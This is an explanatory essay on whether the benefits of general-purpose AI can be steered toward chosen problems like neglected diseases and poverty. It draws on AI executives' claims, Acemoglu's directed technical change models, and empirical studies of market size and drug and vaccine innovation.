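# Can the Benefits of General-Purpose AI Be Directed Toward Chosen Social Problems?

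## What it would mean to direct a general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard cases, and many economists now add artificial intelligence. Such a technology has thousands of uses, and its makers foresee only a few of them. Yet AI companies and some governments promise particular social results from AI, such as curing disease and ending poverty. These promises assume that somebody can direct a very general tool toward chosen problems and chosen people. Economists have studied that assumption for decades, using earlier technologies.

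### The claims about disease and poverty

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, released a video for prospective investors on 10 November 2026, shortly before it first sold shares to the public. In the passage quoted in *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the company, predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He spoke of an "age of miracles" that people could create "if we do this right", and he linked this to safety, saying that the company that handles the risks well will have society's permission to operate. Karl Lauterbach, formerly Germany's health minister, called the timetable impossible.

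Written versions of the spoken claim are more cautious. In September, Amodei predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, as Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. In a letter to investors published with the company's October share registration, Anthropic's founders wrote that AI would speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" a list of diseases. Turner (2026) reproduced the passage in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*. The founders' list differs slightly from the one in the video, adding rare genetic diseases and "the major infectious diseases" and omitting mental illness. The difference matters to the question of who would benefit, since the poorest countries have the most to gain from progress against infections.

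The fullest version is two years older. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, counted from the arrival of "powerful AI". He defined this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to direct laboratory equipment, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

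As EconoTimes pointed out in *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026), Amodei's medical goals were also narrower and differed by disease. He guessed that cancer cases and deaths would both fall by 95% or more, though some rare cancers would remain. He expected Alzheimer's to become preventable but warned that existing damage may be very difficult to reverse. Heart disease was among the ailments he expected to get better treatment. He thought most mental illness "can probably be cured", though conditions that come from the structure of the brain may be harder. He wrote that everything in the essay "could very easily be wrong".

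The dates in the two statements agree. In 2024 Amodei wrote that on an aggressive timeline all this might happen seven to twelve years later, so between 2031 and 2036, and "less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in 2036. But the later sentence replaces four different medical goals with one and omits the condition about powerful AI. Anthropic may regard that condition as nearly met, since it wrote when introducing its Anthropic Institute that AI of the kind Amodei described "is coming far sooner than many think".

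Amodei was much more careful about poverty. He was less confident that AI could address inequality and economic growth than that it could invent things, because economies involve human constraints, corruption and weak institutions. He described a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, with half coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of AI-accelerated technology, but he said this would not happen by default.

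Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made the bolder economic claim at a White House event on AI on 29 September 2026. He called an "age of abundance" the most likely outcome and said that it would bring "universal high income", as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *马斯克放话：AI不会让大家失业 反而实现全民高收入*, traced the phrase to Musk's 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and distinguished it from universal basic income, a regular cash payment large enough to live on. Musk's idea is that AI and robots will produce so many goods and services that the economy can give everyone a standard of living far above the basics. This is a claim about how much an economy could produce, and somebody would still have to pay people the high income that such output would make affordable.

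### Three properties, with electricity as the example

The usual definition of a general-purpose technology comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995). Such a technology is pervasive, meaning that most sectors come to use it. It also has room to improve, so it gets better and cheaper for its users over a long period. Finally, it makes invention more productive in the sectors that use it, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called "innovational complementarities".

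Electricity shows all three. It lit streets, drove trams and turned factory machines, and later it ran kitchens and offices. Generating stations grew larger and more efficient for decades, and the price of power fell. Cheap power then made other inventions worthwhile, including aluminium smelting, domestic refrigeration and radio, none of which the engineers who built the first dynamos had planned.

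The third property creates an incentive problem. When a supplier improves a general-purpose technology, much of the gain goes to users in other sectors, and the supplier cannot charge for all of it. Each group of users also benefits when other groups buy more, because their spending pays for improvements that everybody gets. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that firms acting separately will invest less, and later, than would be best for them all. An AI model may therefore be very valuable to malaria researchers but add little to the income of the company that trained it.

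AI fits the definition fairly well. Anthropic's models show both breadth and improvement. The company took two years to release its first commercial model and three more to reach models that find severe security flaws, do a wide range of real work and help to speed up AI development itself. AI also supports further invention. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predicted structures for biologists to work from, according to Ramesh (2026) in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology" and expect its effects to come gradually, also compare it to electricity. They disagree with the companies much more about speed and scale than about what kind of technology AI is.

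### Complementary investment

Electricity also shows why a general-purpose technology can disappoint for a long time. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with one big motor but kept the shaft and belts, and gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings, but they had to build these and retrain their workers. In the United States, about forty years passed between the first central power stations and the jump in factory productivity of the 1920s.

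The buildings, layouts and skills are complementary investments, which a technology needs before it can deliver its benefits. For AI, they include data, power supply, laboratories, trained staff and reorganised workplaces. Amodei made a similar point with the example of an air force, which gains nothing from more pilots once it has run out of planes. He named five things that limit progress when intelligence is plentiful: the speed of the physical world, data, the inherent complexity of some systems, constraints from laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. Money can buy some of what is missing, such as data, laboratory capacity or a better trial system, but it cannot remove every limit. He expected very capable AI to find ways round many of the limits eventually, so he and more sceptical readers disagree largely about how long that would take.

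Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, estimates that a new drug takes about ten years to develop. Suppose, for illustration, that four of those years go into finding and refining a molecule and six into testing it on people. An AI system that made the first stage ten times faster would cut the total to 6.4 years, and even perfect, instant design would leave the six years of testing. Getting the drug in less than six years would require changing the trials. Amodei thinks this is possible because highly effective treatments need less testing to show that they work. He cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which by his count were approved in nine months.

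The complements are also very unevenly spread. A teaching hospital in a rich city already has reliable power, digital records, sequencing machines and specialists who can act on a model's output, whereas a rural clinic in a poor country may have none of these. The same AI system is therefore likely to do more for the hospital's patients, even if it is free to both. The benefits go first to places that have made the other investments, even if no one intends this.

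### Can AI solve it, and can anyone choose what it solves?

The claims conflate two questions. One is whether AI can solve a given problem at all, such as whether any system could find a way to prevent Alzheimer's with enough data and experiments. The other is whether anyone can make AI solve that problem before others, or for particular people.

A problem can persist because a known solution isn't delivered, or because nobody has found one despite strong demand. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but smallpox went on killing people until a worldwide vaccination campaign eliminated it in the 1970s. For most of that time, the world lacked the means or the will to deliver the vaccine everywhere. The will to treat Alzheimer's already exists, because the disease is common in ageing rich countries and an effective drug would sell very well. Drug companies have spent decades on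 it, but researchers still have not settled what causes it.

Clinical trials can show that an AI-designed treatment works, but showing that somebody directed AI toward it requires comparing the result with what would have happened anyway. Economists call the difference additionality. If a government pays a company to use AI on breast cancer when the company already planned to do so, the payment has not directed the technology, even if the resulting treatment is excellent.

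Anthropic's leaders have described the need for direction differently over time. In 2024 Amodei explained that he talked more about risks than benefits partly because many of the benefits seemed inevitable, with powerful market forces behind them. In a passage that Turner quotes from their 2026 letter, the founders wrote that AI has unusually large externalities, meaning effects on people who are neither buyer nor seller, and that the "natural incentives" of a for-profit business work partly against cultivating the good ones. The founders thus concede that some of the benefits will need somebody to push for them. This is compatible with Amodei's earlier statement, since he had said "many (not all)" of the benefits, and a market might well produce a cancer drug and neglect a malaria drug.

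### Four points at which someone could direct the benefits

People can direct a general-purpose technology by influencing the choice of research problem, the design of products, access to them, and the distribution of the income they earn. All four apply to an AI system that helps design drugs. Typically a researcher picks a protein that plays a part in a disease. The system predicts the protein's shape, proposes molecules that might bind to it, and ranks them by how likely they are to be safe and easy to make. Chemists then make the best candidates and test them in cells and animals, and doctors test the ones that pass in people.

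AlphaFold's predictions cover the proteins of parasites as well as those of human tumours, and the methods that follow work on either. So whoever pays for the researchers, the computing and the trials chooses the problem. Ramesh reports that Anthropic has partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines and has started drug programmes of its own, some of them on rare childhood diseases, including forms of muscular dystrophy. Rare diseases have few patients, so here at least a company is directing its technology at something other than the largest market. Most of the work has not yet reached human testing.

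Design is a separate decision, for both the AI system and the drug. Anthropic sells a research workbench called Claude Science, which MedCity News described in *Anthropic Launches Claude Science to Court Pharma Ahead of IPO* as part of an effort to win drug-industry customers. Designers of a product for those customers can assume large private datasets, well-equipped laboratories and staff who know how to check its output. A tool for a public laboratory with two chemists and an unreliable internet connection would need a different design, even if it used the same model. A drug can also suit some patients and exclude others. Amodei gives the example of malaria, which is hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment each time they catch it; a vaccine that works after one dose would be far easier to deliver. A research team can set out to make a single-dose vaccine or a tablet that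 survives heat, and may accept a somewhat less potent molecule to do so.

Access to a medicine depends on its price, on patents, and on whether a clinic exists to diagnose the patient and supply the drug. Amodei put average annual output per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, so a price that an American insurer readily pays can exceed what an African family earns in several years. He guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI, given a huge effort by philanthropists, governments and companies. Governments and donors can improve access without having had any say in the research, by buying a drug in bulk, negotiating a licence for cheap copies, or paying for nurses and refrigerators, but only if someone has already chosen to develop the drug.

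The fourth and last point is the distribution of income. Even if the drug works and reaches everyone who needs it, the income from its sales could go to the drug company's shareholders, the AI company that supplied the system, the researchers, and the governments that tax them all. The chemists whose work the system now does may earn less than before. Anthropic has some discretion here because it is a public benefit corporation. As it explained in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. However, this duty doesn't specify how much each group should receive, and it binds only Anthropic. Musk's universal high income depends almost entirely on this fourth point, where taxes, ownership and wages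 determine who receives what. Amodei treats wealth inequality as a separate problem from access to medicine, and a harder one.

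## How profit decides what gets invented

In a market economy, people choose research problems mostly by expected profit. The theory of directed technical change explains how profits, prices and policy influence both the kind of technology people invent and the amount.

In 1932 the British economist John Hicks argued that when something used in production becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it, so high wages encourage labour-saving machines. Economists largely ignored the idea for decades, according to Susskind's *Directed technological change* (2025). Some theorists took it up in the 1960s, but they assumed a rule for the direction of technology instead of modelling inventors who choose projects, and their results depended heavily on that rule. Interest revived in the late 1990s, when the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu built models in which inventors choose the most profitable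 project. Economists have since applied the theory to climate change and to the effects of AI on work. Hémous and Olsen, in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, call it "increasingly evident" that the direction of technology responds to economic incentives.

### Price and market size

The standard version comes from Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002). Imagine an economy with skilled and unskilled workers, in which each group makes its own product with its own machines. An inventor can design a new machine for either group and will earn a monopoly profit from selling it. She compares the two profits:

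π_S / π_U = (p_S / p_U)^(1/β) × (S / U)

Here π_S and π_U are the profits from a new machine used by skilled and by unskilled workers, p_S and p_U are the prices of the two groups' products, and S and U are the numbers of workers in each group. β is the fraction of income from production that goes to labour.

The part of the formula containing prices is the price effect. If the skilled workers' product is scarce and therefore expensive, its makers will buy more machines. Because 1/β is greater than one, a difference in prices produces a larger difference in profits. The ratio S/U is the market-size effect. A design costs the same to invent whether a thousand people use it or a million, so inventors prefer the larger group of users.

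The two effects often oppose each other. When the number of skilled workers grows, the market for their machines grows too, but their product becomes more plentiful and its price falls. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the economy can replace one group's work with the other's. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in the relative wage of skilled workers leads employers to use about 2% less skilled labour relative to unskilled. When σ is above 1, a modest fall in price is enough to sell the extra output, so the market size effect is stronger, but when σ is below 1, the price has to fall so far that the price effect is stronger.

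Replacing the prices with the quantities that determine them makes this visible. Leaving out a constant for buyers' tastes, the formula becomes:

π_S / π_U = (N_S / N_U)^(−1/σ) × (S / U)^((σ−1)/σ)

N_S and N_U are the numbers of machine designs that already exist for each group. Suppose the two groups start with equal numbers of workers and designs, so the two profits are equal. Skilled workers then become four times as numerous as unskilled ones. Market size alone would multiply the relative profit by four. If σ is 2, the fall in price multiplies it by 4^(−1/2), or one half, so a machine for skilled workers is now twice as profitable as one for unskilled workers. If σ were 0.5, the price effect would be 4^(−2), or one sixteenth. The relative profit would then fall to a quarter, and inventors would design machines for the scarcer unskilled workers.

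With σ at 2, inventors keep adding designs for skilled workers, and each new design makes the next a little less profitable because the extra output pushes the price down further. If both kinds of machine cost the same to invent, they become equally profitable to invent when skilled workers have four times as many designs as unskilled workers. With technology fixed, the skilled wage would have fallen to half the unskilled wage, but the new machines make the two wages equal again. With σ above 2, skilled workers would earn more than unskilled workers, even though there are four times as many of them. Acemoglu has used this mechanism to explain why technology in rich countries came to favour educated workers as their numbers rose.

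For medicines, each group of users is a group of patients, and the size of its market is the number of patients multiplied by what they or their insurers can pay. The price effect is much weaker for poor patients than in the model, where a single representative household buys everything and a scarce product therefore always fetches a high price. Poor families can't bid up the price of a malaria drug, however badly they need one, so its scarcity doesn't attract inventors.

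### Why the leading technology keeps its lead

Inventors also build on earlier inventions, which gives established technologies an advantage. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, added this to a model of climate policy. Their economy has a clean sector and a dirty one, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. At the start of each period every scientist chooses one sector to work in. A scientist who succeeds improves one machine by a fixed percentage and holds a patent on it for one period. The expected profit from clean research relative to dirty research is:

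Π_c / Π_d = (η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

Each η is the chance that research in a sector succeeds, p is the price of the sector's output, and L is the number of people working in it. The exponent has the same role as before, and α is the share of income that goes to machines. The last ratio is new. In it, A is the average quality of a sector's machines at the start of the period. Improving a good machine by 10% is worth more than improving a poor one by 10%, so past research in a sector makes further research there more profitable.

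Fossil fuel technology began with a large lead over clean technology. If clean and dirty energy can replace each other, that lead attracts all the scientists, and their work widens it. Economists call this path dependence. Acemoglu and colleagues proved in a model that, under these conditions and without intervention, clean technology never improves and dirty production grows until it causes an environmental disaster.

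A subsidy can break the pattern, and under some conditions it can be temporary. As an illustration using the paper's equations, suppose clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, research improves the machines in whichever sector it serves by 10% per period, machines receive a third of income, and the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs, ε, is 4. To move every scientist to clean research, a government must raise the profit from it to about 4.4 times what the market pays. It can then reduce the subsidy as clean machines catch up. After eight periods, clean machines are about 7% better than dirty ones, and scientists keep working on them without a subsidy.

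If the same government waits five periods before acting, it needs a larger and longer subsidy because dirty machines have improved. It must raise the profit from clean research more than elevenfold at first, and it must keep the subsidy for thirteen periods instead of eight. The economy also grows slowly for longer, since scientists spend the subsidy periods improving clean technology, which is less productive.

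The temporary subsidy works only if ε is greater than 1. In that case, as clean machines improve, workers and customers move to them from dirty ones, and the clean market eventually grows large enough to keep scientists working on clean technology without the subsidy. If ε is below 1, so that the economy needs both inputs together, research shifts towards whichever sector is behind, and a temporary subsidy does not change where scientists work in the long run.

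Redirecting research may also fail to solve the problem that motivated it. When ε is above 1 but below 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 in the illustration, dirty production will keep growing even if a temporary subsidy moves all research to clean technology. Better clean machines enlarge the economy, and some of the extra demand goes to dirty inputs. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that this case needs permanent regulation, though they consider strong substitution more realistic for energy. Even with strong substitution, the best policy in their model combines research subsidies with a carbon tax, because a tax high enough to both cut emissions and redirect research would do unnecessary damage.

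Aghion and colleagues, in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, found evidence of path dependence outside the model. Using car-industry patents from 80 countries, they found that what a firm invented depended on its own history and on what other firms had invented. But research is only one reason why old technologies survive. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, ask why dependence on carbon has lasted so long if policy can redirect invention, and they point to older work on how infrastructure, regulation, skills and past investments hold an energy system in place. Because these complementary investments already fit the old technology, a subsidy that ends once clean machines are slightly better may end too early.

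The result doesn't easily apply to neglected diseases either. Solar power can take customers from coal, but a malaria drug can't take customers from a cancer drug because they treat different illnesses. A few years of subsidised malaria research would produce useful knowledge and make later projects cheaper. But the patients would still be poor when the subsidy ended, so companies would have the same reason as before to work on something else. Somebody would probably have to keep subsidising the research until the disease was gone or the patients were richer.

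### When the market picks the wrong direction

So far this explains where research goes, but not whether it should go there. Acemoglu later extended his model to compare the market's choice with the best choice for society, and he focused on two reasons why they differ.

Profit can misdirect invention when nobody pays for the harm a product causes. A company that improves an oil-fired engine earns money from the buyers, while the damage from the extra carbon falls on everyone. If no tax covers that damage, these engines look more valuable to inventors than they are to society, and too many scientists work on them.

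The other is a difference in markups, or how far prices exceed the cost of production. Inventors care about how much of the price is profit, even though a product's value to society lies in everything it does for its users. Acemoglu estimated that markups in American health care were 46% for companies that mainly prevent disease, such as vaccine makers and diagnostics firms, and 170% for companies that mainly treat it. Profit is therefore about 32 cents of every dollar spent on prevention and 63 cents of every dollar spent on treatment. An inventor can earn about twice as much from a treatment as from a preventive product that brings the same benefit for the same spending.

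When Acemoglu put these markups into his model, the best ratio of curative to preventive technology was a little under half the ratio that the market produces. The figure is rough because it depends on sorting whole companies into two groups and estimating markups from company accounts, and he asks readers to treat it with ample caution. A separate comparison of 71 medical technologies also favors prevention, which added about 60% more healthy life per dollar than cures.

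Even if each of these companies judges its own market correctly, their combined choices can still be wrong for patients. Better forecasting or research tools, including AI, would not correct this by themselves, because they would help companies find the most profitable projects more reliably.

### Correcting incentives or choosing projects

Many economists would leave the direction of research to the market once governments have paid for basic science, and they can cite many failed attempts by governments to pick winners. Acemoglu takes that record seriously and assumes that competing companies and scientists are better than officials at trying out methods and carrying out inventions. He would have governments correct distortions they can measure, such as the damage from carbon or a gap in markups, because this does not require them to know more about a technology than its developers do.

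This separates his approach from older industrial policy, in which officials decided which sectors had promise, and from that of Mariana Mazzucato, an economist who argues that the state can be as good an innovator as private companies. A health ministry that followed his approach might pay a bonus for any product that prevents disease, in proportion to the healthy years it adds. A ministry that picks projects would instead pay to develop one laboratory's vaccine, and would lose the money if it chose badly.

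Susskind groups the limits of directed technical change as technical, political and moral, and the debate about Acemoglu's work includes examples of each. The technical objection is that nobody knows enough to direct technical change. A critic writing for the Independent Institute, an American free-market research group, accepts that technology could have taken another path but denies that this makes the path "designable". The critic also objects that the 2002 model divides research into two neat types. Real projects do cross such boundaries, and a ministry that pays extra for prevention will have to decide whether a drug that lowers blood pressure counts. This objection applies less to a carbon tax, which changes the profit from every polluting technology without requiring anyone to classify research.

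Even a well-measured correction can fail for political reasons. Acemoglu (2024) told his students in *14.452 Economic Growth* that new technologies help some groups more than others, so some people will embrace them and others will oppose them. A company that earns a high markup on late-stage treatments has good reason to lobby against a bonus for prevention, and one that sells vaccines has good reason to exaggerate their benefits. Acemoglu acknowledges that corruption and politics spoiled much past industrial policy.

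He compares automation to climate change, where governments now both cut emissions and prepare for higher temperatures. His proposals for automation cover only the equivalent of cutting emissions. A reply in Boston Review argues that societies should also prepare for the possibility that attempts to redirect AI will fail. This seems right, and a government can do so while still trying to redirect AI.

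The moral difficulty is deciding whose benefit counts. Acemoglu's estimates are for the United States. If he counts only the damage carbon does to Americans, the best ratio of dirty to clean car technology is roughly half of what the market produces, but it falls close to zero if he counts damage to the whole world. In medicine, a planner can measure the markup on a cancer drug but not how much a healthy year in Malawi should count against one in Massachusetts, and that weight largely determines how much malaria research is enough. Acemoglu recognises that society may care about who gains, but leaves this out of his main calculations because it is harder to quantify.

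### What cheaper research changes

In this theory, AI is an input that many kinds of research share. If it doubles the chance of success in every field, η_c and η_d in the 2012 formula both double, so their ratio stays the same and scientists have no new reason to change fields. More generally, if AI cuts the cost of research by the same proportion for every target, the ranking of targets by profit per dollar of research does not change.

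However, that model has a fixed number of scientists, so it leaves out the additional research that companies can afford when research becomes cheaper. Projects that were never profitable may become profitable, depending on what share of their total cost falls.

The figures in this example are made up. A drug costs $1 billion to develop, including the cost of failures along the way. After the costs of making and selling it, the drug would bring in $3 billion if it served rich patients, but $0.2 billion if it served poor ones. A third of the development cost goes to discovery, the work of finding and refining a molecule.

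| | Development cost | Profit from the drug for rich patients | Profit from the drug for poor patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1 billion | $2 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| AI cuts the whole cost tenfold | $0.1 billion | $2.9 billion | $0.1 billion |
| AI cuts only the cost of discovery tenfold | $0.7 billion | $2.3 billion | −$0.5 billion |

If the whole cost falls tenfold, both drugs are worth developing. The drug for rich patients is still far more profitable, but this need not matter to the poor patients, who now get a drug even though no one steered research towards them. This is the strongest argument for expecting general progress in AI to help with neglected problems.

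If discovery alone becomes ten times cheaper, the cost falls to $0.7 billion and the second drug still loses money. Even free discovery would leave a cost of $0.67 billion, more than three times the expected revenue, so testing limits the saving in money just as it limits the saving in time. For a company to make a profit, the rest of the process, which is mostly testing, would also have to become more than four times cheaper. A donor could instead cover the loss, which AI reduces from $0.8 billion to a little over $0.5 billion, but somebody would still have to decide to pay.

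The best case also assumes that research can expand. If AI produces many more promising molecules but trial sites and laboratory staff remain scarce, companies will compete for those sites and staff, and the company whose drug would make a profit of $2.9 billion can outbid the one whose drug would make $0.1 billion. Which drugs reach patients would then depend on their unchanged ranking by profit, much as it does in a model with a fixed number of scientists.

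AI is also unlikely to make every kind of research cheaper by the same proportion. It works best where there is plenty of data, and past research produced much of that data. Methods that work for any disease, such as predicting the shape of a protein, spread the gain more evenly, but records of patients and past trials are specific to the diseases already studied. Suppose that AI cuts the whole cost to a tenth for the drug for rich patients but only to half for the other. If a dollar of research on the first drug brought in fifteen times as much revenue as a dollar spent on the second before AI, these cuts would raise that ratio to seventy-five.

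Acemoglu (2022) raised a related worry in a presentation on inappropriate technologies, which are designed for the conditions of rich users and work less well for poor ones. Large companies constantly collect data from their customers, and AI lets them use it to target new products more precisely. He warned that this, combined with automation, could make AI the "mother of all inappropriate technologies". A product fitted closely to the people in the data may suit everyone else less well than a cruder one would.

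## Evidence that prices, purchases and subsidies change what gets invented

Economists have tested the theory mainly on medicines and energy, because drug approvals, trial registries and patents record what people in those fields invented. The tests are difficult because inventions can also create demand. Statins have a large market partly because somebody invented them, so finding more new drugs in bigger markets would prove little. Researchers therefore look for changes in demand that new inventions did not cause, such as an ageing population, a new vaccination rule or a tax on petrol.

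### Bigger markets and new drugs

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American baby boomers to study how market size affects the development of new drugs. As this large generation reached middle age, the market for drugs that young people take shrank relative to the market for those that middle-aged people take. Acemoglu and Linn sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used household surveys to estimate what each age group spent on each category. They held these spending habits fixed and let only the number and incomes of people in each age group change. This gave them a "potential" market for each category that depends on demography and not on how good the available drugs are. They compared it with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1970 and 2000.

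When a drug category's potential market grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4%. The increase was similar for drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States, and there is some evidence that companies developed these about five years ahead, in anticipation of market growth. Much of the 4% response, which looks implausibly large, comes from the way Acemoglu and Linn measured the market. Actual use of drugs also rose by about 4% for every 1% rise in the potential market, so new drugs increased roughly in proportion to actual use.

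The result depends heavily on antibiotics. Without them, the estimate for non-generic drugs falls to 1.7% and is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The result is also better evidence about the mix of new drugs than about their total number. When Acemoglu and Linn stopped adjusting for changes that affected all categories in the same period, the estimate fell from about 4% to 0.22%. Some of that drop probably reflects other things that changed over the thirty years, but it suggests that a growing market mostly draws research away from other diseases. This is partly good news for someone who wants to direct research, since they are trying to change the mix, but patients with those other diseases may lose out.

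Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014; journal version 2015) found a much smaller response in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*. They had sales data from 14 countries for 1997 to 2007, counted the new active ingredients launched in any of those countries, and estimated each drug's lifetime revenue. To separate demand from the effects of invention, they used only the part of revenue that could be predicted from population, deaths from each group of diseases, and national income.

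Their preferred estimate of the elasticity, the percentage rise in new drugs for each 1% rise in expected revenue, is 0.23. This is an average across classes of disease, and a version that assumed the same response in every class gave 0.10. At 0.23, doubling the expected revenue from a class of disease brings about 17% more new drugs. If new drugs rose in proportion to revenue, as Acemoglu and Linn's figures suggest, doubling revenue would double the number of new drugs.

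Dubois and colleagues compare their estimate of 0.23 with the earlier study's 4, which exaggerates the disagreement because the 4 refers to the potential market. The earlier figure is about 1 when measured against actual use, still more than four times theirs. Several things could explain the remaining gap. American prices leave drug companies higher margins than prices elsewhere, so a study of the United States alone may find a stronger response. Having more drugs in a class also increases competition and lowers prices, and the easiest discoveries may already have been made by the later period. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, but the smaller estimate is based on worldwide revenue and fits better with the rising cost of developing drugs.

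It also gives a rough price for directing research. On average, one additional new drug requires about $2.5 billion of extra revenue over its life, in 2007 dollars, or about $200 million a year for twenty years. Dubois and colleagues checked this against accounting estimates, which put development at $0.8 billion to $1 billion per drug and manufacturing and marketing at about half of revenue. By those estimates, a company would need $1.6 billion to $2 billion in revenue to break even. However, a donor who paid this much could get only a minor variation on an old drug, because the count gives it the same weight as a breakthrough.

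### What happens when a government creates buyers

Governments can enlarge a market much faster than demographic change does. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three American policies that were meant to increase the use of existing vaccines but also made it more profitable to develop better ones. A 1986 law protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits by setting up a public compensation fund. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination in full.

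Finkelstein compared clinical trials of vaccines for the six affected diseases or groups of diseases with trials for 26 diseases the policies did not affect. Before the policies, companies started about one trial every two years for each affected disease. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year, and the increase lasted until her data ended in 1999. She found no unusual rise before the policies began, so officials were probably not responding to vaccines that companies were about to launch. Vaccine approvals also rose after seven years or more, by 0.3 to 0.4 a year for each affected disease.

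The hepatitis B recommendation alone raised expected annual sales by $518 million, and Finkelstein calculated that each extra dollar of annual revenue led to about six cents of annual spending on trials. This is a poor return if a government only wants research, but a much better one if it also wants the vaccines, because most of the money pays to vaccinate people.

More trials didn't always improve health. For most of the diseases, Finkelstein judged the extra development wasteful because companies were competing for customers whom an existing vaccine already protected well. The exception was influenza, where she estimated that better vaccines brought greater benefits than giving more people the old one. The existing flu vaccine left more room for improvement, and that room is worth considering when deciding where to create a larger market.

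She also found no clear effect on tests in animals or on patents, which come earlier in development. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) studied a much bigger change, the extension of Medicare to prescription drugs in 2006, and also found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research in the following decade. Other economists had found that the same reform increased early clinical trials. So a larger market seems to get existing ideas tested more readily than it gets scientists to look for new ones. That may be enough for diseases that scientists already understand, but progress on a disease such as Alzheimer's, whose cause remains unsettled, probably requires funding for the earlier stages as well.

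### Why companies test drugs on the sickest patients

A drug's revenue also depends on how long it takes to test. A company usually patents a drug when it discovers it, and the patent lasts twenty years from then, so each year of testing leaves one less year to sell the drug without competition. Trials of cancer drugs normally have to show that patients live longer, which takes much more time when the patients would have survived for years anyway.

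Two trials of prostate cancer treatments illustrate the difference. A private company paid for a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an eighteen-year trial in patients with localised cancer.

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) found the same pattern in a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011.

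| Patients or purpose | Number of trials |
|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | 17,679 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | 10,404 |
| Cancer still in one place | 6,083 |
| Very early cancer that has not invaded tissue | 152 |
| Prevention | 523 |

About 70% of patients with localised cancer survive for five years, compared with about 10% of those whose cancer has spread to distant organs. The counts alone don't show that companies are avoiding long trials, because dying patients may want new drugs more, or treatments for early cancers may be harder to improve.

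Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas to separate these explanations. The FDA has long let companies test drugs for these blood cancers against a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood cell count that predicts survival, so a trial can finish quickly even if patients live for many years. Blood cancers with better survival did not have fewer trials than deadlier ones. Among the deadliest cancers, where trials are short anyway, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials, which makes it less likely that blood cancers are simply easier to study.

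Patients seem to have benefited. *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (American Economic Association, 2015) reports that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, but mostly for the deadliest of other cancers. Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trials. That figure assumes that shorter trials would have had the same effect for other cancers as they did for blood cancers, so it is much less certain than the pattern in the trials.

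A public funder should also prefer research that pays off sooner, all else being equal, so private companies' avoidance of long projects is a problem only if it goes further than the public interest justifies. Where patients' five-year survival rate is ten percentage points higher, there are about 9% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of the larger private drop comes from patent rules and how much from impatient managers. All six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer had relied on either surrogate endpoints or public money for their trials.

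According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions*, the registry covers a non-random subset of the trials in the much larger ClinicalTrials.gov database and gives a biased picture of them. That bias could distort the comparison between public and private trials, though Budish and colleagues found the same contrast between blood cancers and other cancers in data on approved drugs. Another objection, from *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, is that companies mostly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and bowel cancer, several of which have high survival rates. But these are among the most common cancers, so large markets could explain the trials even if companies dislike waiting. Comparing stages of the same cancer is a better test of whether they do.

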